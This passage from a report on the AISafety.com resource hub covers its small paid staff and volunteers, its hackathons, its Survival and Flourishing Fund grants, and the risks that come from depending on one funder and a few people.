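Two of the four were quite new to AI safety when they started on the site. According to *About us*, Robertson ran a video agency until GPT-4 came out in 2023, then closed it to work on AI safety full time. Samworth also entered the field in 2023. So both had recently been through the search for courses, groups and funding that the site is meant to shorten.

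The project has "1.25 salaried employees", one full-time and one part-time. *About us* does not name them, but Robertson is probably the full-time one. More than 30 volunteers have contributed, usually to one project at a time and mostly in development, design and user research. These figures come from an unfinished build of the page, which has placeholder text for plex's biography, so the team may have revised them since.

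The team's posts now list more authors. Robertson is the only author listed on the 2025 posts about advisers, media channels and the new homepage, while the 2026 posts about the founder toolkit and the events page each list seven. The new names include Emily Marais and John Litborn. Volunteers may have become more involved, or the team may just be crediting them more fully.

Volunteers who come for one project are well suited to a finite task like a redesign, but it is hard to ask an unpaid person to check for new events twice a week for years. Much of the value of the paid time is probably in this routine work.

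### The hackathons

The core team also meets volunteers once a year for a four-day hackathon. *AISafety.com Hackathon 2025* invited people to the Hogwarts School of Alignment and Rationality, a house in Kent about an hour from London by train. The event had no dedicated organiser on site, so participants helped prepare the food.

Hackathon participants could choose among tracks for design, new resources, updating existing resources, promotion and the backlog of coding issues, or make up their own. The design track included collecting user feedback and building new designs. The new homepage followed that November, so the hackathon may well have contributed to it.

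The team planned its next hackathon for 17 to 20 September 2026 at the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR), also known as the EA Hotel, in Blackpool. CEEALAR offered participants free accommodation and meals. The team planned to divide people into small groups on the first day, each with its own project. It wanted designers and developers, as well as people with an audience, subject experts and people who could promote individual pages.

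The team does not appear to have published an account of what came out of the 2026 event.

### From Elverlin's own money to grants

At first the hub relied on volunteers' time and Elverlin's money. In the launch announcement, *AISafety.com resources for AI safety*, the team described "a shoestring budget" and said it did not accept donations. People who wanted to help could report problems, comment or volunteer.

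Alignment Ecosystem Development set up a donation page for the site to pay for a designer, a content maker and developer time. The page showed $0 raised towards a first milestone of $100. The team may have changed its mind about donations, or it may never have promoted the page.

Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) did better with a fundraiser for its work as a whole. When the total stood at $13,965, the goal was $15,000. AED wanted some of its volunteers to take on full-time roles, but that sum would not have paid even one person for a year.

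AED may already have had a larger grant by then. Longterm Wiki's *1-year stipend to continue building and maintaining key digital infrastructure* records $99,000 in October 2023 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future. The wiki is a secondary source, but its figure for AED's 2025 grant matches the funder's own. A one-year stipend is also compatible with AED saying it was self-funded for most of its history.

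The 2025 grant came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and evaluations while individual donors decide where their money goes. Its main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to the SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 12 evaluators, called recommenders, took part that year.

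The recommenders estimated how valuable additional money would be to each application at different levels of funding, and revised their estimates after discussing them. Tallinn made similar estimates of the value of deferring to each recommender. The software then simulated many ways of delegating the money to the recommenders, and Tallinn could adjust the amounts at the end.

AED received $91,000 for general support in this round. The six recommenders in the main track accounted for $86,000, and the three in a track on freedom for the other $5,000. The SFF had awarded $10,000 of the total before the round finished. AED's grant did not depend on other donors also giving, whereas many other applicants received part of their money as a matching pledge that did. The grant was about a quarter of one percent of the $34.33 million that the SFF recommended in the round.

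In 2026 the amount rose to $150,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $29,000 from Tallinn and $121,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Ashgro, a charity, received both years' grants on AED's behalf. The fund listed the recipient as AED in 2025 and as "AISafety.com" in 2026, but the stated purpose was still general support of AED, so the money was not reserved for the hub.

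*About us* puts the project's funding at about $100,000 a year from the SFF, which pays for the two salaries and costs such as web hosting. Even if all of it went on salaries, each full-time equivalent would get $80,000. AED does not appear in the SFF's rounds from 2021 to 2024, so this income began only in 2025, a shorter record than "a year" suggests.

### Dependence on one fund

Relying on the Survival and Flourishing Fund has been a little less risky than relying on one person, at least since 2026, when a donor who had not contributed the year before gave about four-fifths of the money. But both donors gave through the same process, and the fund regularly changes the recommenders who assess applications, so a project that one group liked could do worse with the next.

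Some of the hub's partners also depend on the SFF. The 2026 round included money for AISafety.info and $646,000 for CEEALAR, which hosted that year's hackathon. If the SFF gave much less one year, the hub and these partners might lose income at the same time.

The funding also creates a conflict of interest, because the hub's homepage recommends its own main funder, the SFF, as the place to start for people seeking money. The suggestion is reasonable, since the SFF expected to distribute $63.64 million in its main round in 2026 and supports many AI safety organisations. A newcomer would still want to know that the SFF funds the hub, and *About us* discloses who pays for the site.

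The team writes on the same page that its two paid members base their decisions only on what they think will have the greatest impact, and that this approach "has proven to be totally aligned with our funders' goals". There is no sign that the SFF has tried to influence a listing. But if the team and its funders have always agreed, the team's independence has not yet been tested by a disagreement, such as over whether to recommend a different fund or describe the SFF less favourably.

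The small staff is probably a bigger risk than the funder. Another donor could replace $100,000 a year fairly easily, whereas Robertson manages the project, writes most of its public posts and adds many of the listings. If Robertson left or the salaries stopped, volunteers could keep the site online, as they did in 2024. The list of courses would stay useful for some months, but the events page would start to omit deadlines within weeks.
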